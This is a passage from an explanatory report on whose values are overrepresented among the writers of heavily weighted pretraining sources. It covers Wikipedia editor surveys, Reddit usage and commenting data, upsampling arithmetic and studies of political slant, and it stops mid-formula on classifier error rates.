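# Whose values are overrepresented among the authors of heavily weighted pretraining sources

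## What it means for a group to be overrepresented in training text

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, and it acquires most of its abilities from text that people wrote. Some groups write far more of the public web than others, and the companies and institutes that train models then repeat some sources and discard much of the rest. Wikipedia, the discussion site Reddit, the programmers' question site Stack Overflow, the research-paper archive arXiv and public software code appear in many training recipes. The people who write this material may therefore have outsized influence on models' answers about politics, religion or family life.

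A group is overrepresented in training text when its share of the text exceeds its share of some population, and people can reasonably disagree about which population to use. It is easy to mistake facts about a source's contributors for facts about the text. For example, even if we know the share of men among Wikipedia's editors, how that share affects the articles, let alone a model's opinions, is a separate empirical question.

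### How a model learns from text

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, by far the longest stage, the model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. The standard objective, which appears in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), is to make the following quantity as small as possible on average over the training text:

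$$-\log p_\theta(x_{k+1} \mid x_{1:k})$$

Here $x_{1:k}$ is the text so far, $x_{k+1}$ is the next token, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers. The formula has no term for truth, good sense or authorship.

A language model's predictions depend on how often statements appear in its training text. Suppose the words "the best form of government is" occur ten times in a collection, seven times before "democracy" and three times before "monarchy". The prediction that scores best on those ten passages gives "democracy" a probability of 70%. Now suppose the developers include the source of the three monarchist passages twice. The count becomes seven to six, and the best prediction for "democracy" falls to 54%, although the authors' views are the same. Long strings rarely recur in real text, so a model has to generalise from similar passages, which makes the influence of any one source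 much harder to trace than in this example. Still, repeating a text has roughly the same effect as adding more people who write the same thing.

Developers start with a pool of all the cleaned text they have available, then drop some of it and repeat some of it to make the mixture that the model trains on. A source's upsampling factor is its number of tokens in the mixture divided by its number in the pool, so a factor above 1 means repetition and a factor below 1 means the developers left some of the source out. They often choose among web pages with a quality classifier, a small model that scores pages by how closely they resemble chosen examples of good text.

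*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the pretraining pool and the training mixture for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data in full. The pool held about 9 trillion tokens and the mixture about 6 trillion. Papers from arXiv had an upsampling factor of 2.4 but still made up less than 1% of the mixture. So "heavily weighted" can mean that developers repeat a source a lot or that it makes up much of the training text, and a source can meet one definition without meeting the other. Only a source's share of the mixture shows how much of the text a community wrote, because the upsampling factor reflects the developers' preferences.

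Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and does not yet behave as an assistant. Midtraining comes next and is much shorter, taking 100 billion tokens for Olmo 3. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually on more specialised data such as code and mathematics. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, "the thing that actually talks to you" (*Who Put the I in AI?*, 2026), using example conversations, people's preferences and rewards.

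### From writers to answers

A claim that some community's values end up in a model has to get through five questions:

- Who writes the text?
- What values do those people hold?
- Does their text carry those values?
- How much weight does the text get in training?
- What positions does the finished model take when someone asks?

The answers to the last question are the model's stated values, meaning its positions on survey questions or on statements it must accept or reject.

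*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gave an early account of this chain, focusing mostly on how voices drop out of it. Fewer people in poor countries have internet access. Harassment and uneven moderation drive some people who are online off the big platforms. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, follow links, so they tend to miss sites with few incoming links, such as the blogs where some older people write about ageism. Filters then remove more pages. One widely used collection dropped every page that contained any of about 400 "bad words", most of them sexual, which also removed pages that LGBTQ people had written about their own lives.

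Bender, Gebru and colleagues' account of how text goes missing from training data holds up well, but their argument about values draws its conclusion too quickly. They concluded that white supremacist and misogynistic views are more common in English training data than in the general population, but their figures for who contributes to Reddit and Wikipedia were counts by sex and age, which don't show what those contributors believe or write. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites 2016 survey figures in which 43% of Reddit users called themselves liberal and 19% conservative. These figures hardly rule out misogyny on the site, but they show why researchers have to measure views separately from demographics.

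Knowing that a source's writers are mostly men or mostly American helps identify their values only if they share the values of other men or other Americans. Volunteers who write encyclopedia articles or answer programming questions are probably not typical of those groups. Researchers can survey the writers directly, ideally with questions that other people have also answered. The usual basis for comparison is the World Values Survey, a repeated survey of beliefs and values. Since 1981 it has covered more than 120 countries with almost 90% of the world's population, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. Researchers have merged its latest complete round with the European Values Study, and the combined dataset has answers from over 156,000 people in 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's notice of *new dataset versions*.

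One measure of political views is the left-right scale, on which people place themselves between "left" and "right". European surveys have asked the question since 1973, according to the list in GESIS's *Left-Right Self-Placement*. The question is easy to ask, but the answers are hard to interpret. Bauer, Barberá and colleagues, in *Is the left-right scale a valid measure of ideology?*, used a German survey of 3,469 people that also asked what the two words brought to mind. Some thought of parties, others of communism or social justice, and the associations varied with education, residence in the former East or West, and position on the scale. Because people understand the words differently, two communities with the same average score may agree on little.

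Even a very lopsided set of authors might leave little trace of its opinions in some sources. An encyclopedia can require a neutral tone and a published source for each claim, and other editors delete whatever breaks those rules. You can't tell a programmer's view of abortion from a function that sorts a list. But rules about tone don't determine which subjects get attention. Gururangan and colleagues report that of the ten people English Wikipedia mentions most often, seven are US presidents, two are prominent figures in Christianity, and the only woman is Queen Victoria. To measure slant in the text itself rather than infer it from the authors, researchers often sort documents by their politics and report a left-to-right ratio, which is the number classed as left-leaning divided by the number classed as right-leaning.

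A large, opinionated community can have almost no effect on a model if its text makes up a tiny share of the training mixture or if a filter removes most of it. A few thousand people can have a large effect when developers repeat their text several times during training.

**From training to answers.** Training text contains many incompatible positions, and which one a base model continues depends heavily on the prompt. Other people then influence the model during post-training. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point to the annotators who label data and rank a model's outputs, and to the project managers and clients who often decide which values those annotators should apply. Developers also make their own choices. If an assistant's answers resemble those of Reddit's users, Reddit's text may be the cause, or the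 annotators or the company's staff may hold similar views. The resemblance alone is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Counting authorship

The part of the chain that runs from writers to weighted text lends itself to arithmetic. Let $w_s$ be the share of the mixture that comes from source $s$, and let $a_{gs}$ be the share of that source's text that group $g$ wrote. The group's share of all the training text is then

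$$T_g = \sum_s w_s \, a_{gs}$$

If men wrote 80% of an encyclopedia's text and 55% of the rest of a corpus, and the encyclopedia makes up 10% of that corpus, then men wrote 57.5% of the whole (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.55). If the developers double the encyclopedia's share to 20%, men's share rises to 60% (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.55).

That change is smaller than one might expect from the 80%. A source shifts the total by its weight times the gap between its authors and everyone else, which here is 0.10 × 25 points, or 2.5 points. If the source had only the 0.04% share that Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks have in Olmo 3's pretraining mixture, the same gap would shift the total by 0.01 points.

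Values for $a_{gs}$ are harder to find than values for $w_s$, because they must be shares of text and most surveys count people. If a site has 100 writers, 60 of them men, and five of the men write half the text while the other 95 people split the rest evenly, then men are 60% of the writers but write 79% of the text. Real sites can be similarly uneven. Gururangan and colleagues note that anyone can edit Wikipedia, but a fairly small number of people are responsible for most of its content. A survey of a site's readers is even less suitable, since reading adds no text to the site and even an account holder may never post.

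A source is sometimes named after a community that did not write it. To train GPT-2, one of its early models, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. Gururangan and colleagues found that the most common sites in an open replica of that collection included the BBC, *The Guardian* and *The New York Times*, so journalists wrote much of the text that Reddit users selected.

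Machine-written text is a newer complication. For midtraining, Ettinger and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite Reddit threads as multiple-choice questions. Reddit's users supplied the subject matter and the model generated the wording, so it is not obvious whom to credit in $a_{gs}$.

Pages on the rest of the web seldom record who wrote them. Gururangan and colleagues considered a full count of authors too difficult, so they studied American high-school newspapers, because they could match each school to census data for its area. The 55% in the example above was an assumption. If the true figure for the other nine-tenths of the corpus were between 50% and 70%, men's share of the whole would be between 53% and 71%. Even a careful survey of encyclopedia editors would not narrow that range much.

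$T_g$ counts the fifth copy of a document as much as the first. Ettinger and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, report that the benefit of repeating a document falls rapidly after a handful of copies, and they repeated no web text more than seven times. A group's influence on the model may therefore grow more slowly than $T_g$.

### Overrepresented compared with whom?

The representation ratio divides a group's share of the text by $P_g$, its share of a reference population:

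$$R_g = \frac{T_g}{P_g}$$

Men are about half of the world's people, so in the example their ratio rises from 1.15 to 1.20 when the encyclopedia's share doubles, while women's ratio falls from 0.85 to 0.80.

Using internet users rather than the whole population as the reference group makes little difference for gender but matters much more for income. According to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, 79% of men and 74% of women are online. Men are therefore about 52% of users, which lowers the ratio for men from 1.15 to 1.11. ITU puts internet use at 93% in high-income countries and 32% in low-income ones, against 76% for the world. At those rates, a set of low-income countries with 10% of the world's people would have about 4.2% of its internet users. If their residents wrote 4.2% of a corpus, they would be represented in proportion to their share of internet users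 (a ratio of 1) but badly underrepresented relative to their share of the world's population (0.42).

A third possible reference group is the adults of a single country, which is tempting because good national polls exist. Suppose university graduates wrote 60% of a corpus. Their share of the corpus would be 1.5 times their share of adults in a rich country where 40% are graduates, but 6 times their share of adults worldwide if that were 10%.

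None of these reference populations is neutral. Comparing writers with internet users can show whether the people who could have written did so, but it takes unequal access as given, and unequal access was the first problem Bender, Gebru and colleagues raised. Ettinger and colleagues kept only English web pages for Olmo 3, and comparing its writers only with English speakers would hide the absence of everyone else. For a product that people use all over the world, the world's population seems the better default, and choosing a narrower reference needs a reason.

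Psychologists had a similar argument earlier about their research subjects. *The Weirdest People in the World?* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2010) introduced the label WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, to describe the societies most of those subjects come from. It cited a count of leading journals in which 96% of subjects came from Western countries with 12% of the world's population, a representation ratio of 8. The highest possible ratio for those countries is 8.3. Men are half of humanity, so their ratio could not exceed about 2 even if they wrote every word. A modest ratio for a large group can therefore reflect a serious skew.

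## Who writes Wikipedia

Volunteers write Wikipedia in more than 300 languages. The nonprofit Wikimedia Foundation runs the servers and rarely edits the text. Most editors work under pseudonyms, so researchers know them mainly through voluntary surveys. About 80% of the editors in those surveys are men.

### What the surveys found

The Wikimedia Foundation surveys active editors every two years. The latest published survey ran in March and April 2024, in 29 languages, according to the Foundation's *Community Insights* page. Wiki Education's *Wikipedia is missing people and perspectives* (2025) reports that 80% of respondents identified as men, 14% as women and 5% as gender diverse, while 4% preferred not to say. The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose several answers. Women's share of editors is roughly 0.28 times their share of the world's population. Among American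 editors, the share of women is a little higher, at 16–18%, and has not changed significantly in recent years.

The gaps by race in the United States are at least as large. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains university students to edit, set the 2024 answers beside census figures:

| Group | Share of US editors | Share of US population | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80.3% | 71% | 1.13 |
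| Black or African American | 3% | 14.2% | 0.21 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 3.2% | 19.5% | 0.16 |

Asian Americans were overrepresented in the first round that asked about race, as Wiki Education's *Changing the face of Wikipedia* (2021) notes.

Editors are also highly educated. In the Wikimedia Foundation's 2018 survey, 85% had some education beyond secondary school, and the most active editors were more educated than the rest (*Community Insights/2018 Report/Contributors*, 2018). *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) describes the 2018 respondents as 90% men, mostly white, mostly graduates and aged 30 or over. The claim about race can't come from that survey, because the Foundation first asked about race in a later round, and only in the United States.

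*Can we cite Wikipedia?* also reports that nearly 75% of contributors are in five English-speaking countries. That looks too high for Wikipedia as a whole, since Seets, Lieb and Smith (2026) report in *Wikipedia at 25* that only 45% of active users contribute to the English edition. Even the English edition is less American than people often assume. When Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2017) surveyed editors of its political and scientific articles for *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds*, 64 of the 118 who replied lived outside the United States.

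Newer figures should come from the Wikimedia Foundation's next full survey, *Community Insights 2026*. The Foundation sent it out on 16 April 2026, according to the survey's task page, but had not begun the analysis as of June.

### Who answers a survey

For the 2026 round, the Foundation drew a sample of active editors, invited them by email and planned to weight the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its real size. This works for traits the Foundation knows for everyone, such as which language edition a person edits, but the Foundation doesn't know the gender of people who ignore the email. If women ignore it more often than men, the survey will understate their share even after weighting by language.

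Let $s$ be women's true share of editors, $s_{\text{obs}}$ their share of the answers, and $r_w$ and $r_m$ the rates at which women and men respond. With only these two groups,

$$\frac{s_{\text{obs}}}{1-s_{\text{obs}}}=\frac{s}{1-s}\times\frac{r_w}{r_m}$$

If women responded to a survey three-quarters as often as men, a true share of 18% women would appear as 14%. The actual ratio of response rates, $r_w/r_m$, is hard to find because no one has a random sample of editors to compare with.

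Benjamin Mako Hill and Aaron Shaw found a way around this in *The Wikipedia Gender Gap Revisited* (2013). They started from a 2008 survey by the Wikimedia Foundation and a United Nations University institute in Maastricht, which recruited volunteers on Wikipedia. Respondents included 43,793 people who described themselves as occasional or regular contributors, according to Wikipedia's article on its own community. Women made up only 12.7% of these contributors, and 17.8% of those who were adults in the United States.

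The same survey also questioned readers, and Hill and Shaw used their responses to check whether it undercounted women. Women were about 40% of the adult American readers who answered. Within two months of that survey, the Pew Research Center asked a representative sample of American adults about Wikipedia, and close to half of those who read it were women. So women who read Wikipedia were less likely than men who read it to fill in the questionnaire.

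Hill and Shaw then pooled the American readers from both surveys. They used the traits recorded in both to estimate how likely each type of person was to appear in the volunteer survey rather than in Pew's. They gave more weight to editors of the types that were unlikely to answer the volunteer survey. This raised the estimated share of women from 17.8% to 22.7% among adult American editors, and from 12.7% to 16.1% among all editors.

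The formula gives a similar result. If women were half of the readers but 40% of those who answered, $r_w/r_m$ was about two-thirds, and correcting 17.8% by that ratio gives about 24%. Hill and Shaw's estimate is a little lower because their model also used traits other than sex.

Their method assumes that women who edit are as likely to avoid surveys as women who only read, and the worldwide figure also assumes that the American pattern holds elsewhere. Both assumptions are hard to check. Still, Bayer (2024), in *New survey of over 100,000 Wikipedia users*, defends 22.7% as one of the best estimates of the share of women among American editors in 2008.

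The same correction isn't valid for the 2024 figure because the Foundation now recruits editors differently. It would raise the figure from 14% to about 18%. No plausible correction removes the imbalance. If women were half of all editors, they would have to respond about one-sixth as often as men to make up only 14% of respondents.

### How few people write most of the text

Even a perfect survey of editors would not show who wrote the articles. According to Wikipedia's page about its editors, 775,435 registered editors changed the English edition at least once in 2024, and about half were new accounts making their first edits.

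*Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky et al., 2007) traced the words that readers saw back to the editors who added them. The 10% of editors with the most edits had written 86% of those words, and the top 0.1% had written 44%. These figures are nearly twenty years old and give more weight to popular articles, so they are a poor guide to the exact shares today. But writing was so concentrated among a few editors that men's share of the text could be well above or below their 80% share of editors.

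Counting edits is even less useful. Seets and colleagues report that approved automated programs, called bots, made nearly 40% of all edits in 2024. Much of their work is repairing links, updating statistics and removing vandalism, which adds little prose.

In some languages, bots wrote a large part of Wikipedia. The edition in Cebuano, a language of the southern Philippines, has the second-largest number of articles because a Swedish linguist's program generated articles in bulk. It had 6.1 million articles at the start of 2025 but relatively few active users. The English edition has around 7 million of Wikipedia's 66 million articles, or about 11%, but it has 45% of the active users and has received 49% of page views since 2015. Its editors matter most for a model like Olmo 3, whose developers kept only English web pages.

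### What editors believe

Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales guessed in 2006 that its community was slightly more liberal than the American public, but said there were no data or surveys to support this. The evidence has improved only a little in the twenty years since.

*Surveying Wikipedians* (Cruciani, Joubert and colleagues, 2023) is the largest attempt to collect data on Wikipedia contributors' values. In June and July 2023, a banner on Wikipedia in eight languages linked to a questionnaire of 200 questions, including some on political beliefs. More than 200,000 people opened it, 100,332 started it and 10,576 finished, or about one in nineteen of those who opened it. The people who finished were therefore unusually patient, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

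Cruciani and colleagues published the data without results, so Bayer charted the answers to the left-right question, which ran from 1 (left) to 10 (right). More people placed themselves left of centre than right of it, but a substantial group chose 10. Another 11.7% replied that the distinction meant nothing to them. Bayer did not weight the answers by language or otherwise correct them, and acknowledged that the chart might reflect a fault in the data. The cluster at 10 looks odd, and some of it may come from people who weren't answering seriously.

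A bigger problem is that anyone who visited the site could take part. Most visitors never edit, so the chart mostly describes readers. The questionnaire asked whether respondents had ever contributed, so someone could analyze the contributors' answers separately, but no such analysis seems to have appeared. Even then, "left" would mean different things to respondents in eight languages, as it did to the Germans Bauer and colleagues surveyed in German alone.

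**Inferring politics from edits.** Shi and colleagues avoided the need for a questionnaire by looking at which political articles people work on. They took Wikipedia's categories for American liberalism and American conservatism and measured how much text each editor had added to the articles in each. If an editor added $K$ bytes of text to political articles altogether and $X$ of those to conservative ones, the score is

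$$\frac{X+a}{K+a+b}$$

which they then stretched to run from −1 (only liberal articles) to +1 (only conservative articles). The constants $a$ and $b$ keep people with few edits near the middle.

This score is a weak guide to an editor's opinions. Shi and colleagues tested it by messaging 500 editors, of whom 118 replied. Among the 28 left after they excluded independents and people outside the United States, the correlation between the score and party allegiance was 0.35, so the score accounts for about 12% of the variation in allegiance. Of the 27 editors they messaged whom the score classed as moderately conservative, only 1 replied. The score can also be wrong because a liberal who regularly rewrites articles about conservatives comes out as a conservative.

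Shi and colleagues found that the average score of an article's editors approaches zero as the number of editors grows, and described this as articles attracting more balanced attention. The trend is partly arithmetic, because averages of large groups vary less than averages of small ones, and the formula keeps casual editors' scores near zero anyway. A score of zero also means equal attention to two categories of article, which is not the same as a balance of political views.

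Shi and colleagues' main result was that politically mixed groups write better articles. One extra unit of variance in the editors' scores multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by about 18.6 for articles on politics, 2.06 for social issues and 1.90 for science. But a full unit is a large difference, equal to the gap between a group whose members all have the same score and one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and in the same model an increase of that size would raise the odds by about 12%. Shi and colleagues also caution that people who choose to work with opponents may differ from those who avoid them.

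The survey replies still make the proposed mechanism believable. A third of respondents knew of politically motivated disputes, and one described a fierce argument over an article related to homosexuality but admitted that it improved the article. This evidence doesn't show whether the community as a whole leans left or right, because the quality ratings don't measure slant and the survey was far too small to estimate a party balance.

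There is one indirect clue about editors' religion. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* cites Mandiberg (2020), who found much less editing from American counties with strong religious practice. Religious Americans may edit less, but counties also differ in many other ways, such as age, income and education, and the people who edit from a religious county may be its least religious residents. Nobody seems to have asked editors the World Values Survey questions, so there is no direct comparison of their values with the public's.

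### How far the articles carry their authors' views

Wikipedia has rules meant to keep editors' opinions out of its articles. The main one is the neutral point of view (NPOV), which *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou et al., 2025) divides into two parts. Editors must avoid loaded language, and they must give each viewpoint "due weight", meaning space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. An article on the Earth, for example, does not give half its length to the view that it is flat. A biased source can still count as reliable if its facts are right, and an article can be harsh about someone if most of the reliable sources are.

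An editor who wants to add an opinion to Wikipedia needs to find it in a publication that other editors accept. This reduces the influence of the editor's own politics but increases that of the journalists and academics who wrote the sources. Editors also decide which sources are reliable. When Johnson and colleagues wrote, the English edition's editors accepted *HuffPost* except on politics, and *Forbes* only for articles by its own staff.

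Yang and Colavizza examined 29 million citations in English Wikipedia and found a moderate liberal lean in the news sources cited. Johnson and colleagues object that only 16.6% of those citations could be matched to a political score, and that the matched citations are not representative. They also rightly note that a lean in the citations may come from editors' choices or from what the press chose to cover.

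Perhaps the clearest values in Wikipedia's text are about evidence. Steinsson (2023) traced how its articles became firmer against pseudoscience and conspiracy theories as editors gradually interpreted the neutrality rule more strictly and those who favoured fringe theories lost disputes and left. Someone who distrusts universities and large newspapers will find the articles slanted, regardless of the editors' views on economic issues such as tax.

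The economists Greenstein and Zhu made the best-known measurements of party slant on Wikipedia. They used a list of phrases, such as "civil rights" and "illegal immigration", each scored by which party in Congress says it more, and measured an article's slant by the phrases it contains. In *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012) they applied this method to 28,382 articles on US politics as they stood in January 2011. Early articles mostly leaned Democratic. The average later moved towards the centre, mainly because people wrote new articles with the opposite slant, and much less because people revised the old ones.

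They later compared about 4,000 Wikipedia articles with their counterparts in the expert-written *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. The Wikipedia articles leaned more Democratic, especially those with few revisions, though articles on immigration leaned Republican. Heavily revised articles were more moderate. Johnson and colleagues attribute much of the gap to Wikipedia's longer articles and wider range of topics rather than to tone.

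This is decent but narrow evidence that the early encyclopedia used more Democratic than Republican vocabulary. Johnson and colleagues point out that 60% of the political articles contained none of the phrases. An article about border policy may also use a Republican phrase only because it describes a Republican proposal. And the study of slant over time uses data that end in 2011, long before current models' training data was collected.

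In *Is Wikipedia Politically Biased?* (2024), written for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, David Rozado measured how positive or negative Wikipedia's text was around the names of public figures. He found that it was mildly to moderately more negative for those on the right.

However, sentiment scores mix an author's attitude with the subject matter. A neutral sentence about a politician's fraud conviction scores as negative, and so does a spiteful one. If politicians on the right had more scandals in the period, or the press covered their scandals more, neutral articles would show the same gap. Johnson and colleagues recommend sentiment analysis only for closely matched texts, such as an article and the sources it cites. Four of these five researchers work for the Wikimedia Foundation, so they have an interest here, as does Rozado's publisher, but their objection is right.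 Rozado's result is consistent with both left-leaning editors and editors who faithfully summarise a left-leaning press.

In an experiment, Kalla and Aronow (2015) added well-sourced positive and negative facts to the Wikipedia biographies of US senators. Editors removed the negative facts more often and faster for sitting senators of both parties, but this difference did not appear for retired or dead senators. So at least for politicians in office, editors seem to protect the subject more than they favour a party.

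**Language models as judges.** The launch of Grokipedia in October 2025 prompted the newest studies. Elon Musk's company xAI generates this encyclopedia with its model Grok and promotes it as less biased than Wikipedia. For *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) collected both encyclopedias' articles on 1,394 politicians who had served in governments around the world. They asked four language models to rate each article from −2 (strongly biased against its subject) to +2 (strongly biased in favour), then checked whether the ratings were linked to experts' descriptions of each politician's party.

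The models rated 70% of Wikipedia's articles neutral, compared with 61% of Grokipedia's. Wikipedia's articles were slightly more favorable to politicians from parties more supportive of LGBT equality, with ratings 0.077 points higher per standard deviation of support. The association with openness to immigration was about half as large. A party's economic position made no significant difference on Wikipedia, but Grokipedia's articles were clearly more favorable to politicians from economically right-wing parties (0.221 points per standard deviation).

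The statistical model explained 5.9% of the variation in the ratings of Wikipedia articles. That figure overstates the role of ideology, because the model also included large differences between the four judges. Claude rated 25% of all articles neutral, while DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. Vlahos and colleagues did not compare the ratings with human ones. Johnson and colleagues warn that nearly every commercial model has learned from Wikipedia. The judges may therefore have learned what a neutral tone is from the text they were rating. That would hide a slant that runs through all of Wikipedia, but it would be less likely to hide kinder treatment of one group of politicians.

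Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, applied a different kind of model to biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For each sentence, the model estimated the probability that the author supports conservatives and the probability that the author supports liberals. An article's "lean" is the first probability minus the second, averaged over its sentences. For the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, each one-unit increase in the conservatism of their votes was associated with an increase in lean of 0.210 on Wikipedia and 0.437 on Grokipedia.

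Koch and Posztos illustrate the difference with Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, who signed a law restricting abortion. Wikipedia's sentence reports only that he signed it. Grokipedia's begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate", and the estimated probability that the author is conservative rises from almost zero to almost one.

Both encyclopedias cover the same people, so the comparison suggests that Wikipedia's editors, under their rules, write less like a politician's supporters than Grok does, but it can't show that Wikipedia is neutral. Koch and Posztos acknowledge that their classifier cannot distinguish taking sides from describing someone's positions, and they interpret only differences between the two encyclopedias. If every Wikipedia article leaned left by the same amount, the slope of 0.210 would not change.

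**Choice of subjects.** All these methods assess existing articles, but editors' interests probably have more effect on which articles get written. About 20% of the biographies in the English edition are of women, according to Wiki Education, up from less than 16% a decade earlier, when volunteers began a campaign to write more of them. Editors are only partly responsible for the low share, because there was also less coverage of women in older books and newspapers. But the share rose because volunteers thought the gap mattered and worked to narrow it, without any change in the rule on neutral tone.

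The rules also depend on having enough people with different views to enforce them, which small editions may lack. In 2014, fewer than two dozen people made more than 100 edits a month to the Croatian Wikipedia. Far-right nationalists controlled it from around 2011 until 2020, and its articles promoted their version of Croatian history.

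## Who writes on Reddit

Reddit is a discussion site made up of forums called subreddits, each about a topic such as a city, a hobby or a political party. Unlike Wikipedia, it has no site-wide rule that writers must keep their opinions out of the text, so its text is likely to show those opinions much more directly. Pollsters have good figures on American Reddit users, who tend to be young, educated and Democratic. But most users write little or nothing, and researchers know much less about the people who write the text.

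### Who uses the site

*Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) reports that 26% of American adults used Reddit, up from 18% in 2021, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,022 people. About 40% of college graduates used the site, compared with 28% of people with some college education and 15% of those with a high-school education or less. Roughly half of adults under 30 used it, according to Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025). Men were more likely to use it than women (29% against 23%, according to the trade magazine JCK), and Democrats were more likely to use it than Republicans.

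The Pew Research Center repeated the survey in the first half of 2026, and the share of American adults who use Reddit barely changed, at 25%. The table compares those results with the 2021 figures in Pew's *Who uses YouTube, WhatsApp and Reddit*. The last column divides each group's rate of use in 2026 by the rate for all adults, which gives the group's representation ratio among American users. The group's ratio in the text on Reddit may differ.

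| Group | Used Reddit, 2021 | Used Reddit, 2026 | Representation ratio, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 23% | 27% | 1.08 |
| Women | 12% | 23% | 0.92 |
| Ages 18–29 | 36% | 40% | 1.60 |
| Ages 30–49 | 22% | 35% | 1.40 |
| Ages 50–64 | 10% | 18% | 0.72 |
| Ages 65 and over | 3% | 6% | 0.24 |
| High school or less | 9% | 12% | 0.48 |
| Some college | 20% | 27% | 1.08 |
| College graduates | 26% | 36% | 1.44 |

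In 2026, 32% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans used Reddit, counting independents with the party they lean towards. Black Americans, who are scarce among Wikipedia's editors, used Reddit at about the average rate (26%).

Assuming men are 49% of adults, their share of American Reddit users fell from about 65% in 2021 to about 53% in 2026. Some of that drop may come from the survey method, because Pew interviewed people by phone in 2021 and now lets them answer online, on paper or by phone. Gottfried and Park advise caution when comparing results from before and after that change.

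Older machine-learning papers, including "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, describe Reddit with the Pew Research Center's 2016 figures. Only 4% of American adults used the site then, and 71% of those who got news there were men. An earlier Pew survey found that 15% of online men under 30 used Reddit, but only 5% of online women of that age. These figures describe today's users poorly, but they are still relevant to training data because archives of Reddit comments go back to 2005, and the older comments came from that smaller, more male group.

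In summer 2025, Verasight asked 1,509 adults almost the same question as Pew, and 45% said they used Reddit (*Fewer than half of Americans use Reddit*). Verasight recruits some of its panel online, which probably brings in people who use more websites. Pew's 26% is more credible because Pew wrote to randomly chosen addresses and nearly half of its respondents answered on paper.

### Why news readers are different

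Pew Research Center also profiled people who regularly get news on Reddit in *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025). In August 2025, 67% of them were men, 41% had a college degree, and only 2% were 65 or over. Democrats and people who leaned Democratic made up 63%, and Republicans and people who leaned Republican made up 34%.

This shouldn't be used as a profile of Reddit's users. Only 35% of American users regularly get news there, according to Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026), and those users are self-selected. Someone who visits only for dishwasher repair advice is a Reddit user but won't be counted among the news readers.

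Reddit's news readers differ most from its users overall by sex. Men are 67% of news readers but only a little over half of all users. The groups are closer in politics. If the two parties have about the same number of supporters, Democrats are about 62% of the users who favour either party and 65% of the news readers who do. News readers also seem less educated than other users. If a little over a third of American adults are graduates, the rates of Reddit use imply that about half of its users are. These comparisons combine different surveys, so gaps of a few percentage points mean little.

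### How few accounts write most of the comments

Pew mainly asks whether people "ever use" Reddit, so its figures include people who have never posted. Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025), in *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, counted the comments each account made in each month of 2021. On average, about 10 million accounts commented each month, across some 200,000 subreddits. That year, about 46 million American adults (18%) used Reddit. Even if every commenting account had belonged to a different American adult, only about a fifth of American users would have commented in a typical month. The true share must be lower, because many commenters live elsewhere.

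Among the accounts that commented during the month, 20% wrote 84% of the comments, and about half commented only once. That half wrote at most about 7% of the comments, because the bottom 80% of accounts wrote only 16% in total, and the others in that group wrote at least two each.

*Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of comments on news articles, points out that measures like these understate the inequality because they leave out everyone who only reads. It cites a rule of thumb that about 90% of an online community's users never contribute.

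Writing is even more concentrated in big subreddits. Machado and colleagues found that the number of comments in a month, $C$, grows faster than the number of people commenting, $U$:

$$C \approx U + 0.33\,U^{1.27}$$

By this formula, commenters leave about two comments each per month in a subreddit with 100 active people, about five in one with 10,000, and about 15 in one with a million. The extra comments come mostly from a shrinking fraction of very active users, although this concentration seems to level off in the largest subreddits.

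Chance alone doesn't explain the differences between large and small subreddits. Machado and colleagues kept each person's comment counts but shuffled which subreddits they belonged to, and the differences almost disappeared. If the differences arose only because large subreddits have more chances to include a few compulsive commenters, they would have remained after the shuffle.

These counts are an imperfect measure of authorship because they treat a one-word reply and a long essay alike, leave out the posts that start discussions, and count accounts, some of which are automated. Still, they show that the views of a few million heavy commenters shape the text far more than those of the typical user.

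### Guessing who the writers are

The best available clue about heavy commenters is a survey of frequent users. The polling company Morning Consult found that 63% of Americans who use Reddit at least several times a week are men and 42% are millennials. Men make up a larger share of these frequent users than of all users. Their share may be higher still among people who write a lot, but some frequent users may read without posting.

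Reddit doesn't require users to make their age, sex or country public, so researchers studying the writers directly have to infer these traits. Some users state them, for example by writing "28F" in a request for relationship advice. Researchers can collect such statements, train a classifier to recognise the same traits from those users' other comments, and apply it to everyone else. They can also infer country from spelling, posting hours, or activity in a subreddit about a particular city.

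Estimates of this kind depend heavily on the classifier's error rates. Let $p$ be men's true share of commenters, and let $a_m$ and $a_w$ be the shares of men and women whom the classifier labels correctly. It will label the following share of commenters as men:

$$p_{\text{obs}} = p\,a_m + (1-p)(1-a_w)$$

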